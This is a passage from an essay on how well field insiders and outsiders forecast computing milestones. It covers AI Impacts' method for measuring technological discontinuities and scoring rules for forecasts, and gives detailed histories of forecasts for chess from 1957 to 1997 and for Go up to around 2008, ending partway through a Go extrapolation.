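# Did field experts or outsiders foresee the big jumps in computing?

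## Insiders, outsiders and how a discontinuity is measured

The easiest computing forecasts to check are those about milestones, which are stated achievements that a machine reached on a known date. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in a match in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, in 2016. Computers have also made rapid gains in recognising images, predicting protein structures, using language and doing research mathematics. People published predictions about each of these beforehand. Some worked in the field and some had no connection with it, so their forecasts can be compared to see who foresaw the milestones and how far off the rest were.

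The answer matters because governments rely on experts when they plan for AI. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that policymakers routinely consult experts when a technology is new and uncertainty is high. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, describe the available forecasting methods as nascent and say that too few forecasts have reached their target dates to calibrate them. Expert opinion also changes considerably. In a large survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, AI researchers' median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey one year before.

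Writers on AI risk often add that the experts have a poor record. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes a typical claim, that AI has "consistently surprised experts for over a decade". But its evidence combines forecasts by experts and generalists. One of its main examples is a 2021 contest to predict scores on AI benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). The entrants were professional superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong measured record in forecasting tournaments. The same passage adds that AI experts guessed even lower.

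Other evidence points the opposite way. A 2022 tournament on long-term risks brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups performed about equally well on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. On AI, though, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that respondents had underestimated progress, superforecasters especially. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, and also found AI experts more accurate than superforecasters and the public. He found that only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Such results are hard to interpret when "expert" can mean anyone with a relevant title.

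### Kinds of forecaster

An insider here is someone who works on the problem or field that a forecast is about, and everyone else is an outsider. Insiders differ in what they know. Builders, such as chess or Go programmers, write the systems that attempt the milestone, and they know where current programs fail and which ideas people have already tried. Task specialists, such as grandmasters, structural biologists and mathematicians, know the human skill or the science but may know nothing about AI. Laboratory staff work at the company or group making the attempt and may have seen unpublished results. They also have a stake in the outcome, which is one reason Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

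Outsiders are just as mixed a group. A physicist or economist who comments on AI has scientific training and perhaps a useful analogy, but no daily contact with the problem. Superforecasters are skilled at forecasting. Most of them earned the label by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored, and Murphy and colleagues cite evidence that their advantage lasted over several years. The tournament's questions were geopolitical, so this evidence doesn't show that the skill carries over to AI. Members of the public usually have neither scientific training nor forecasting skill, but they make a useful baseline.

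The same person can be an insider for one purpose and an outsider for another. When chess programs were still weak, a grandmaster could say as well as anyone what a strong player sees in a position, but may have known less than a hobbyist who wrote chess software about how fast programs were improving and why. The hobbyist, in turn, may have misjudged how much stronger a champion was than the players the program already beat. Forecasting when a machine will beat a champion requires both kinds of knowledge, and few people have both.

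Surveys usually sort people more coarsely. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel recruits computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers, and compares them with superforecasters and the public. Murphy and colleagues classify people by their current employer, so someone invited for well-cited papers who now works at a leading AI laboratory counts as industry. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Federal Reserve working paper, compares a similar set of five groups.

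This is a sensible way to find the people whom officials would call, but it works less well for finding insiders, because who counts as an insider depends on the question. An economist on the panel is an insider on AI's effect on jobs and an outsider on a mathematics benchmark score. The panel has no category for mathematicians, the task specialists for that benchmark. Murphy and colleagues found that their four expert groups gave much the same forecasts, with small differences that were rarely statistically significant. This could mean that the kind of expertise matters little, or that each group mixes insiders and outsiders on any particular question. The similarity is not evidence of accuracy, since all four groups could be wrong.

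### Sizing a jump

People tend to call a milestone a "leap" when it surprised them, so the word doesn't help in judging whether it should have surprised them. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, uses a definition that doesn't depend on anyone's reaction. Its working guide, *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, defines a discontinuity as a sudden gain on a performance measure, and its size as the number of years by which the gain ran ahead of the earlier trend.

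The calculation needs at least two points before the jump. Suppose the measure stood at y₀ in year t₀ and at y₁ in year t₁, and then reached y₂ in year t₂. The earlier yearly rate is

r = (y₁ − y₀) / (t₁ − t₀)

and the size of the discontinuity, in years, is

D = [(y₂ − y₁) − r(t₂ − t₁)] / r

The bracket is the gain beyond what the old trend would have delivered, and dividing it by r converts it to years. In an invented example, the best parcel-sorting machine handles 10 parcels a minute in 1990, 40 in 2000 and 160 in 2003. The rate from 1990 to 2000 is 3 parcels a minute per year, so the trend would have added 9 by 2003. The actual gain is 120, which exceeds the trend by 111, so the discontinuity is 111 / 3 = 37 years.

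Those numbers can also be read as exponential growth. The machine's speed quadrupled between 1990 and 2000, which is one doubling every five years. On that trend, the step from 40 to 160 is two doublings, or ten years of progress in three, so the discontinuity shrinks to 7 years. AI Impacts counts a jump as moderate from ten years and large from a hundred, so the hypothetical machine is a moderate discontinuity if the trend is linear but too small to count if it is exponential.

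The researchers use judgement to choose between readings of a trend. They treat a trend as linear or exponential unless it is very clearly something else, and lean towards exponential when in doubt. They also decide where a trend starts, so if a curve is flat for decades and then steepens, they may measure the rate from the bend. After a single jump they keep the old trend, and they generally accept a new, faster one only after a second jump. They call a jump "robust" if a researcher judges it to be a clear break from a well-established trend.

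The size of a discontinuity can depend heavily on the past trend it is measured against. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and it was some 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in the size of British warships. But warship sizes had been following something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that bends upwards ever more steeply, and the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve (Grace, 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*).

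Whether an advance counts as a discontinuity also depends on the measure. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy released per weight of explosive, but AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) found no clear progress in the cost of achieving the same explosive effect. The first transatlantic telegraph was a vast jump in speed for a 140-character message, but a ship was still faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words.

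AI Impacts applied the method to 38 trends (Grace gives both 37 and 38) in about 21 technology areas. Ten events produced a large and robust discontinuity, worth more than a century of earlier progress, in at least one measure. Grace lists the Pyramid of Djoser, the *Great Eastern*, the transatlantic telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866, the Paris Gun of 1918, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile and a superconductor from 1987. Another 53 events produced smaller or less clear-cut jumps.

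Of the trends studied, 32% had at least one large, robust jump. That share is too high to serve as a base rate for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. AI Impacts treats it as a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* counts 12 "big" discontinuities among 50 technologies, and if only a third of those would pass as large and robust, as its author supposes, the share falls to 8%. Grace puts the chance of a large, robust jump in any single year at about 0.1% per trend, though such jumps still supplied about 14% of all the progress in the average trend. A forecaster who always extends the old curve will therefore look right in almost every year but miss a sizeable part of the progress.

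Grace also noticed that jumps tend to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Of the 38 trends, 15 had a sharp change in rate, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, the old trend predicts progress poorly for some time after a jump.

### Breaks in a curve and breaks in expectations

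Discontinuities are jumps in measurements, and they often do not coincide with what surprises people. The first intercontinental missile, in 1957, was roughly 500 years ahead of the trend in how fast a military payload could cross the Atlantic. Grace argues that this jump was still plausibly foreseeable from the trends in rockets and aircraft together. A missile that coasts unpowered for most of its flight must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the ocean, while the fastest aircraft in the record reached 288. Rockets were also improving faster than aircraft, so the record was bound to jump once rockets had the range.

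Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, brought the opposite sort of surprise. Physicists understood their leading theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 a ceramic reached roughly that temperature. This was not far out of line with earlier progress, and the shock was mostly that such a material could superconduct at all. The much larger jump came a year later, when a related ceramic passed 90 kelvin, but by then theorists were already less confident. Almost everyone regards penicillin as a revolution, yet US deaths from syphilis, one of the main diseases it was first used to treat, show no jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate.

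Computing milestones are especially prone to this confusion because many of them are thresholds. A program can improve steadily for decades and then one day pass the best human, which makes the progress look sudden. AI Impacts measured two AI trends, chess ratings and image-recognition error rates, and found no jump of ten years or more in either, though Grace warns that two trends are a small sample.

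When progress is smooth, a forecaster needs the right measure, its rate of improvement and a fair idea of the level required, and an outsider can extrapolate from those. Extrapolation won't predict a sudden jump unless, as with rockets, another technology is visibly catching up. Otherwise, the forecaster has to know why progress has been slow and what might remove the obstacle. Insiders seem better placed to know this, though those who know an obstacle best may also be the most convinced that it will stay.

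### Scoring the forecasts

Many older forecasts give only a date. The simplest score for these is the wait ratio, which is the predicted wait divided by the actual wait. If someone said in 2000 that a milestone was 20 years away and it arrived in 2005, the wait ratio is 20 / 5 = 4. A ratio above 1 means the milestone came sooner than predicted, and a ratio below 1 means it came later.

The ratio has three problems. It grows as the event gets closer, even if the predicted date stays the same. The same prediction of 2020, made in 2004, gives 16 / 1 = 16, although the date is still wrong by 15 years. A forecast of "never" has no finite ratio. Most seriously, nobody can compute the ratio until the milestone arrives. A list of past successes leaves out everything enthusiasts promised that still hasn't happened, so it tends to make pessimists look worse, and optimists better, than they were.

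Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, avoid the last problem by scoring pace instead of arrival. They compared events with their own published scenario of rapid AI progress and found that its quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the predicted speed, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At a steady 65%, an event that the scenario placed 12 months away would take a little over 18 months, a wait ratio of 0.65. This method requires the forecaster to have predicted a whole path, not just a date.

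Two scores are standard for probability forecasts. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A 20% forecast for an event that then happens scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and higher is better. The same 20% forecast scores ln 0.2 = −1.61, while an 80% forecast would have scored −0.22.

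Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters do best, on average, by stating what they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but states p, the expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on p, and it is zero when p equals q. Murphy and colleagues tie their panel's pay to proper scoring rules for this reason, and they cite earlier work in which doing so made forecasts more accurate.

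The Brier and log scores can differ sharply in how they compare forecasters when an event they had nearly ruled out happens. Suppose one person gives a milestone 1%, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are almost identical, 0.98 and 0.998, but their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9. Whether that difference should count depends on how the forecasts are used. Someone deciding whether to prepare for the milestone might care a great deal about a tenfold difference in the odds.

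Neither score is very informative alone, since a forecaster who takes only easy questions will score well. Groups can be compared fairly only if they answered the same questions. Even then, the outcomes of AI questions tend to be correlated, because a fast year raises scores on most benchmarks at once. In such a year, someone who simply expected fast progress will beat a more careful forecaster on all of them, so a dozen such questions may be closer to one independent test than to twelve.

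## Chess: forecasts drawn from the rating curve, 1957 to 1997

Chess is a good place to begin, because one rating scale covers both people and programs. The Elo system, which the World Chess Federation adopted in 1971, converts the gap between two players' ratings into an expected score. A player with a lead of x points should take, on average, a share of the points equal to

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−x/400))

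Players with equal ratings are expected to split the points, while a player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score just under 76% of them. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* gives 2200 as the rating that usually marks a master and 2500 as the rating required for a grandmaster. Garry Kasparov, the champion who lost to Deep Blue in 1997, was the first person to pass 2800. A forecaster could therefore use the world champion's rating as a target and estimate when the best program would reach it.

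### From search depth to a date

Chess programs of the period chose their moves mainly by search. A program listed its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers to those, and so on to some depth. It then scored the final positions and worked backwards to the move with the best outcome against good defence. Programmers call one move by one side a ply.

Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990), in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*, explain that each extra ply of search multiplies the number of positions by about 38, the number of moves available in a typical position. Alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines that cannot affect the choice of move, cuts the factor to about six, so a computer that runs six times faster can search one ply deeper in the same time.

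In the 1970s programmers found that rating rose almost in a straight line with depth, by about 200 points per ply. Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle with Joe Condon at Bell Laboratories, got the same figure by playing Belle against itself at different depths. On this rule of thumb, a machine that becomes s times faster gains

200 × (log s / log 6) points

which is about 77 points for a doubling of speed and about 770 for a thousandfold increase.

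Nobody needed this rule to get a date, though. It was enough to take the champion's rating, subtract the best program's and divide by the programs' average yearly gain. Hsu and colleagues give suitable figures. Northwestern University's program passed 2000 in 1979, and Belle passed 2200 in 1983. Deep Thought, which Hsu and fellow graduate students built at Carnegie Mellon University, stood at 2552 by the summer of 1990. That is 50 points a year from 1979 to 1983, and 50 a year again from 1983 to 1990. Their article also puts Kasparov's record at about 2900 on the same American scale. Starting from Belle in 1983, the sum is

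(2900 − 2200) / 50 = 14 years

and so 1997, the year of Deep Blue's victory.

Getting the exact year right was partly luck. Two ratings are little evidence for a trend, and Kasparov wasn't yet champion in 1983. American ratings also ran about 150 points above international ones, according to the chess master David Levy (*Oral History of David Levy*, Computer History Museum, 2006). Comparing Belle's American rating of 2200 with an international rating of 2800 for the champion would have given 1995. Still, every plausible version of the calculation gives a date in the 1990s.

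### Forecasts without a curve

The best-known early forecast came from Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who also worked on computer chess. He said in a 1957 talk that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but he did not base this on ratings. He also expected computers to write music that critics would value (Muehlhauser 2016). At the time, no program could play a full game of chess by the normal rules. By 1967, the best program was about as good as an average tournament player. The champion's defeat came 40 years after the talk, so the wait ratio is 10 / 40 = 0.25.

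Simon's generation based its forecasts on a theory rather than a trend. Many early AI researchers believed that great chess playing contained the essence of human thought, so a program that played great chess would also capture how people think. On that view, progress depended on understanding the mind, and a few good insights might be enough.

The same belief led to a famous bet. In 1968 Levy, then the Scottish champion, beat the AI pioneer John McCarthy in a casual game at a party in Edinburgh. McCarthy replied that a program would beat Levy within ten years. Levy, who had easily beaten a well-known program a few weeks earlier, offered to bet £500, more than half a year's salary. Donald Michie, the leading British AI researcher and the party's host, took half of the bet. Seymour Papert of MIT joined about a year later and proposed a five-year limit, but Levy refused because he thought it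 unfair to Papert. The chess programmer Ed Kozdrowicki also joined, and Michie raised his share around 1974. By then Levy stood to win or lose £1,250.

Levy won the bet in Toronto in 1978 by beating Chess 4.7, the strongest program of the day, 3½ to 1½. He lost one game, when he tried a risky tactical opening out of curiosity. He won a second, five-year bet by beating the program Cray Blitz in 1984. Deep Thought beat him 4–0 in December 1989, a score he had predicted. That was 21 years after McCarthy had predicted a wait of ten, a wait ratio of 0.48, and 20 years after Papert had predicted five.

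McCarthy wrote in the letter he sent with his cheque that he had expected to win with an intelligent program, but the real progress had come from programs that examined enormous numbers of positions in a fairly dumb way. Part of the error was that he was too optimistic about the approach he believed in and hadn't counted on the one that worked. Levy was a task specialist who taught programming and had recently played the machine in question, so he had a much better idea than the AI researchers of how far off master level was.

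Other chess players erred in the opposite direction. Winter's *Chess and Computers* collects many of their remarks. In 1963 three Soviet grandmasters discussed on television whether the champion of 2000 would be a man or a machine. Yuri Averbakh thought machines would be able to compete with masters and even grandmasters in about 35 years, which was a decade too late. Vasily Smyslov thought a machine could not play better than a person. That year the American writers I. A. Horowitz and P. L. Rothenberg expected humans to keep the title for "centuries to come" unless someone built a fantastically fast computer. Bobby Fischer, however, wrote in 1968 that a computer could eventually become champion, since it couldn't be as hard as putting a man on the moon.

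### Levy's line and the 1989 poll

After 1984 Levy stopped betting, because he could see serious progress coming. He published a forecast in *When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?* (Levy, 1986). He had plotted the ratings that programs achieved in events against people from 1967 to 1985, fitted a straight line and extended it to the champion's level. Levy and the computer scientist Monty Newborn covered the subject again in the first chapter of their 1991 book *How Computers Play Chess*. Jay Whitley, a reader, summarised that chapter in a chess newsgroup thread that opens with *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps, 1993), and gave the year on Levy's graph as 1994. The forecast wait from 1986 was therefore 8 years and the actual wait was 11, a wait ratio of 8 / 11 = 0.73.

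Levy later remembered the date as 1997. He told the Computer History Museum in 2005 that the line had reached that year and that the prediction was "spot on", and he repeated the date in HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play* in 2016. Both dates could be right if the 1986 article put champion-level play in 1994 and a match victory later. Otherwise the 1993 version deserves more weight, even though it is second-hand, because it dates from before anyone knew which answer would be correct. Either way, the forecast was off by no more than three years.

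Levy's personal opinion was much further out. At the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship in Edmonton, 43 computer scientists and strong players estimated when a program would be able to defeat the world champion. Everyone in the poll was an insider of some kind. Whitley reports these results from the book:

- The mean of the answers that named a year was 2005.
- The median was about 2000, by Whitley's own reading of the list.
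- Feng-hsiung Hsu, Deep Thought's designer, said 1994.
- Larry Kaufman, later a co-author of the Rybka program, said 1995.
- Robert Hyatt, the builder of Cray Blitz, said 2000.
- Levy said 2014.
- David Cahlander said never.

The median forecast was three years late and the mean was eight years late. A few distant dates pull the mean later, and it can't include answers of "never", which would have pushed it later still. The median can include them because it depends only on the order of the answers, and "never" comes after any year. The median's wait ratio is 11 / 8 = 1.4, a good result for a poll of people who disagreed by decades.

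Levy's forecast of 2014 was 17 years late, although the line he had drawn was at most three years early. Before the 1997 match he still doubted that IBM could improve Deep Blue enough in 15 months. In 2005 he attributed this doubt to many years of hearing people predict progress faster than it came. The same experience may have shaped his answer in 1989, since he had made money from such mistakes. The failed forecasts were real evidence about researchers' hopes, but Levy's line was based on the programs' results.

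The poll's question also left it unclear whether a single game would count. Hyatt, who had answered in Edmonton, took it to mean a match. One contributor to the newsgroup thread expected a program to win a game in 1996 but not a match until 2020. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in one game in February 1996, though it lost that match 4–2.

### Builders and champions

By 1988 the best machines were close enough to grandmaster strength that both sides made short-range forecasts, which differed sharply. In January that year a reporter asked Kasparov whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000. He answered "No way" and offered to advise any grandmaster who had difficulty against one. Ten months later Deep Thought beat Bent Larsen, a former contender for the world title, in a tournament in California. Kasparov had in effect predicted a wait of at least 12 years for something that took less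 than one, a wait ratio above 14. In 1989 he told a French magazine that no machine would ever beat him. When Deep Thought's builders described their next machine to him, he conceded that it might beat ordinary grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!"

People who built chess programs also predicted too early, but by smaller margins. Few people were better placed to judge than Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence chess champion who had built a leading program, Hitech. After Larsen's defeat, he predicted that a computer would surpass the world champion within a few years. Rocks's *'Deep Thought' in chess* reports the prediction as three years, and Keene's *Computer slayer* (1989) reports it as four. Rocks, who wrote a New Zealand newspaper's chess column, also observed that programmers' predictions had been wildly optimistic and that every chess writer who said "never" had been proved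 wrong.

Hsu and colleagues extrapolated furthest. They planned a machine about a thousand times faster than Deep Thought, which would examine a billion positions a second. At 200 points per ply, this implied a rating of about 3400, some 500 above Kasparov's best, and they thought the machine might win as soon as 1992. The forecast overestimated both the machine's speed and the value of searching deeper. Deep Blue arrived five years later than that and examined 200 million positions a second. Each extra ply was also adding less to a machine's rating. Regan notes that Thompson and Condon had already found diminishing returns beyond seven plies, and Netlib (1995), in an account of chess on parallel computers, put the gain from doubling speed at only about 40 points for machines above 2500. Deep Thought's 750,000 positions a second and Deep Blue's 200 million are about eight doublings apart.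 At 77 points each, those doublings would have taken a machine from 2552 to nearly 3200, but at 40 points each they give about 2870, close to Kasparov's level.

Berliner also had doubts once he looked at the data. In 1990 he and his colleagues reported on a large set of games between versions of a program and concluded that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not reach world championship level in the foreseeable future. Murray Campbell co-wrote both that paper and the forecast of 3400, so the disagreement was not simply between rival teams. Regan observes that Deep Blue ended up between the two predictions.

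Other computer scientists expected a long wait. At a 1991 conference panel, Tony Marsland predicted that the champion would lose an informal game to a computer within a decade and a 12-game match within 25 years (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence*). Jonathan Schaeffer, who also built chess programs, thought that conventional methods would fall short for a long time. He argued that it was still easy to find positions that a computer could not understand, and that a thousandfold increase in speed would not help. He was probably right about such positions, but a program did not have to handle every position to win a match.

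### Hyatt and the isolated passed pawn

Hyatt's forecasts show that studying an obstacle closely can make a forecast worse. At a 1984 panel, which Marsland describes in a 1990 volume with a preface by Thompson, Hyatt expected a computer to become the undisputed expert around the end of the century. Newborn said five years, Thompson said only that it was inevitable, and Marsland said never, or not until the limits of human skill were known. Hyatt still said 2000 in the 1989 poll, but in March 1993 he moved his date to between 2010 and 2020.

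Hyatt changed his mind because of a problem he had been puzzling over for a couple of years. A passed pawn has no enemy pawns that can stop its advance, and an isolated pawn has no friendly pawns beside it to defend it. A pawn that is both may win the game or be lost, depending on how quickly each side can bring pieces to it. Hyatt could usually tell which by looking, but his program would have had to search through the creation of the pawn and the regrouping of both sides' pieces, much further ahead than it could search. Two weeks earlier, it had created such a pawn against a rival program, become tied up defending it, and been lucky to draw. Hyatt thought that rules of this general kind would get programs past masters, but that Kasparov would survive the tactics and exploit the gaps.

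Hyatt was right that programs lacked chess knowledge, but he overestimated how long it would take to add. Deep Blue's speed only doubled between its defeat in 1996 and its victory in 1997, which adds less than half a ply of search depth. In *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), Simon and Munakata attribute most of the improvement to chess knowledge, including a larger library of openings and a better ability to weigh features differently in different positions. In the decisive second game of the 1997 match, Deep Blue outplayed Kasparov in a slow strategic struggle, the kind of game programs had always handled badly.

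He also had the numbers for a better forecast. Two days after revising his date, he wrote that Kasparov was no more than 200 to 300 points above the best programs. At 50 points a year, the programs would close that gap in four to six years, between 1997 and 1999.

### How the forecasts compare

Measured in calendar years against the 1997 match, the wait ratios are as follows.

| Forecaster | Kind of insider | Year of forecast | Predicted year | Wait ratio |
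|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | builder | 1957 | 1967 | 0.25 |
| Newborn | builder | 1984 | 1989 | 0.38 |
| Hyatt | builder | 1984 | about 2000 | 1.2 |
| Levy's straight line | task specialist | 1986 | 1994 | 0.73 |
| Berliner | builder and task specialist | 1989 | 1992 or 1993 | 0.38 or 0.50 |
| Hsu | builder | 1989 | 1994 | 0.63 |
| Median of 43 | mixed | 1989 | about 2000 | 1.4 |
| Mean of 43 | mixed | 1989 | 2005 | 2.0 |
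| Levy's own answer | task specialist | 1989 | 2014 | 3.1 |
| Kasparov | task specialist | 1989 | never | none |
| Hsu and colleagues | builders | 1990 | 1992 | 0.29 |
| Marsland | builder | 1991 | 2016 | 4.2 |
| Hyatt | builder | 1993 | 2010 to 2020 | 4.3 to 6.8 |

Levy's line did well, and so did the poll's median and Hyatt's first forecast, but their ranking depends on the 1997 rematch, which could easily have gone the other way. Levy judged that the 1996 machine was 150 to 200 points weaker than Kasparov. At the usual rate of improvement, it would still have been about 90 to 140 points behind 15 months later, and Kasparov would have been expected to win the rematch comfortably. Levy expected him to, and Kasparov's loss stunned the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan. Kasparov resigned the second game in a position that was a draw. In the last game he played two opening moves in the wrong order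 and lost quickly.

If Kasparov had won in New York, the milestone might have come several years later. Regan's record of later matches shows Vladimir Kramnik, then a world champion, drawing with a commercial program in 2002 and losing to one in 2006. Against a 2006 milestone, the 1994 line would have a wait ratio of 0.4, and the poll's mean of 2005 would be almost exactly right. So the rating curve predicted the crossing to within about a decade, and it looked more precise than that because Kasparov lost in New York. "Never", "centuries", Simon's ten years and the forecast of 1992 would have been wrong either way.

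Chess programs kept improving steadily long after the match. AI Impacts found no jump equal to ten years of progress in chess ratings from 1984 to 2018. The ratings come from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against one another on standard hardware. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* reports one notable jump, in 2008, equal to four years of progress, and part of it came from the association's move to faster computers. The ratings don't cover special-purpose machines such as Deep Blue, so they don't establish whether those machines improved as smoothly. Regan made a rougher check by rating machines on the quality of their moves. His estimates rise from about 2120 for Chess 4.7 in 1978 to 2850 for Deep Blue in 1997, with error margins of hundreds of points, and he too describes the progress as steady.

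The steady rise in ratings is the main reason why extending the curve in a straight line gave better forecasts than most experts did. Players saw what programs still got wrong and concluded that something essential was missing, while builders assumed that the next machine would arrive on time and gain as much from its speed as the last one had. The rating curve already reflected the usual delays, the diminishing returns on speed and the gradual addition of chess knowledge, so forecasters who used it did not have to judge which of these would matter most. Moravec's *ROBOT* (1998) attributes the climb to a handful of good ideas and a ten-millionfold increase in the number of move sequences that machines could explore, and few people in 1970 would have forecast either separately.

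Outsiders could have used this method, since the ratings were public and the arithmetic is simple. But the person who published the line was an insider, who knew which results to plot and that the champion's level was the right target. His own estimate was 20 years later than the line's and less accurate.

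## Go: forecasts drawn from the known obstacles, 1997 to 2016

When Deep Blue won in 1997, Go programs were so weak that hardly anyone thought of extrapolating from their level to the champion's. Forecasters instead considered why the programs played badly and guessed how long the problems would take to fix. Go players and programmers largely agreed on the reasons and were correct about them, but most overestimated how long it would take.

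In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capturing enemy stones by enclosing them. Amateur grades rise from about 30 kyu for a beginner to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan upwards. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan. A weaker player can start with handicap stones on the board, each of which makes up for about one amateur grade. Professional grades are closer together. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, a computer-go.info page that plots results between people and leading programs, counts three professional grades as one stone and rates a 9-dan professional equal to a 9-dan amateur.

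### Too many moves and no way to keep score

Chess programs relied on searching a tree of moves to a useful depth and quickly scoring the positions at the end of it, and Go allowed neither. Jonathan Schaeffer, who had doubted in 1991 that conventional methods would suffice even for chess, later worked on a Go program called Fuego. He and his colleagues Martin Müller and Akihiro Kishimoto described the difficulty in IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* (2014). A chess player has roughly 40 possible moves at each turn, while a Go player can have more than 250, and a Go game lasts several times as long. Feng-hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's designer, estimated that searching Go as deeply as Deep Blue searched chess would at first sight take a machine a million times faster.

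Scoring positions was the harder problem. A chess program can add up the values of the pieces and adjust for where they stand. Hsu thought Deep Blue scored a single position no better than an average amateur, but the machine made up for that with speed. In Go all stones are alike, and their value depends on whether the opponent can eventually capture them. Working that out for one group may take a search of a thousand to a million positions. A typical game has more than ten such groups at once, and the fate of one can affect its neighbours.

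As a result, faster processors did little to strengthen Go programs between about 2000 and 2006, according to computer-go.info. Chess programs were still using extra speed to search deeper during those years.

In 1997 Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, told *The New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, or even longer, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Google's New AI Can Beat Human Champions at the Game of Go*. His evidence was that a reasonably intelligent person could learn the game and beat every existing program within a few months. At the end of that year the leading program, Handtalk, played three trainee professionals with an 11-stone head start and won two of the games, which puts it at around 6 kyu, the level of a moderate club player. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 19 years after Hut's forecast, a wait ratio of at least 100 / 19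 = 5.3. Builders did not necessarily forecast any better. Schaeffer recalled in 2014 that ten years earlier he hadn't expected a computer to beat Go's grandmasters in his lifetime.

Hut's argument shows that programs were weak and that nobody yet knew how to make them strong. But a list of obstacles doesn't show how soon somebody will overcome them. People who know the obstacles well can easily miss this, as Hyatt did in chess. Each failed attempt is mostly evidence about the methods already tried.

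### Monte Carlo search and its supposed ceiling

Around 2005, programmers found a way to do without a scoring rule. In Monte Carlo tree search, the program follows the tree of moves it has examined to a promising position at its edge. From there it plays random legal moves for both sides until the game ends, when it is easy to see who won. It adds the result to the record of every position along the way, extends the tree by one position and starts again. If the random games end in wins 73% of the time after one move and 54% after another, the first move looks better. The program concentrates on moves that have done well or that it has hardly tried, so it spends little time on most of the 250 options.

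This method avoided the scoring problem and eased the problem of too many moves. It also suited parallel computers, so programs could use extra processing power again. In August 2009 the program Fuego beat Chou Chun-hsun, one of the world's top players, in an even game on a small 9-by-9 board. On the full board, the program Zen rose from 1 dan to 5 dan on KGS, an online Go server, in about two years.

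Many people then made the same forecasting mistake with the new method. Ingo Althofer, who followed the programs closely, recalled in a March 2012 forum discussion that several Monte Carlo programmers had expected the method to stop improving fairly soon, and that he had believed them. By then Zen had beaten the 9-dan professional Masaki Takemiya with a four-stone handicap, and Althofer admitted in *Provocative Question* that he no longer knew what to expect.

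One player in the same discussion argued that programs would need a new approach to reach solid professional strength, because they still had no good way to evaluate a position. This diagnosis was accurate, and AlphaGo's designers supplied both a new approach and a good way to evaluate positions. Another player thought a program might beat a professional in an even game in about ten years, but it took three and a half.

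### Three calculations

Hsu had tried to work out how the obstacles might give way. In IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007), he argued that a machine of world-champion strength could be built within ten years by the brute-force methods of Deep Blue. His plan had three parts:

- Cut down the tree. Hsu wanted to combine alpha-beta pruning with null-move pruning, which drops a line if the program would still stand well after giving its opponent a free move. He estimated that the two together reduce the number of moves that matter at each turn to about its fourth root, so that the tree would grow no faster in Go than it had for Deep Blue in chess.
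- Reuse the results of local fights. Most battles in Go take place in one part of a large board, so a program could store the outcome of a fight and use it again until something nearby changed. Scoring a position might then take no more than a million steps.
- Wait for the hardware. Hsu expected a hundredfold gain from putting a modern design on one chip, another hundredfold from running 480 such chips together and a third from ten more years of progress in chips, a million times Deep Blue's speed in all.

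Hsu's wait ratio is 10 / 9 = 1.1, which is very accurate, but he was wrong about the method. He preferred exhaustive search and thought Monte Carlo methods would not play a significant role in a machine that could beat the best players, but AlphaGo relied on them. He deserves less credit than the ratio suggests, although asking how an obstacle might be overcome led to a better date than asking what current programs couldn't do.

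Robert Hearn, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, did extrapolate a trend, but he chose one that left out most of the progress. In August 2008 a program called MoGo, running on a supercomputer, beat the 8-dan professional Myungwan Kim with a nine-stone handicap. One of its programmers said that with twice the computing power it won 63% of games against the version without. Hearn took this to be worth half a stone, so a full stone required four times the power, or about four years of hardware progress. Kim thought eight stones would make a hard game, which left eight stones to gain:

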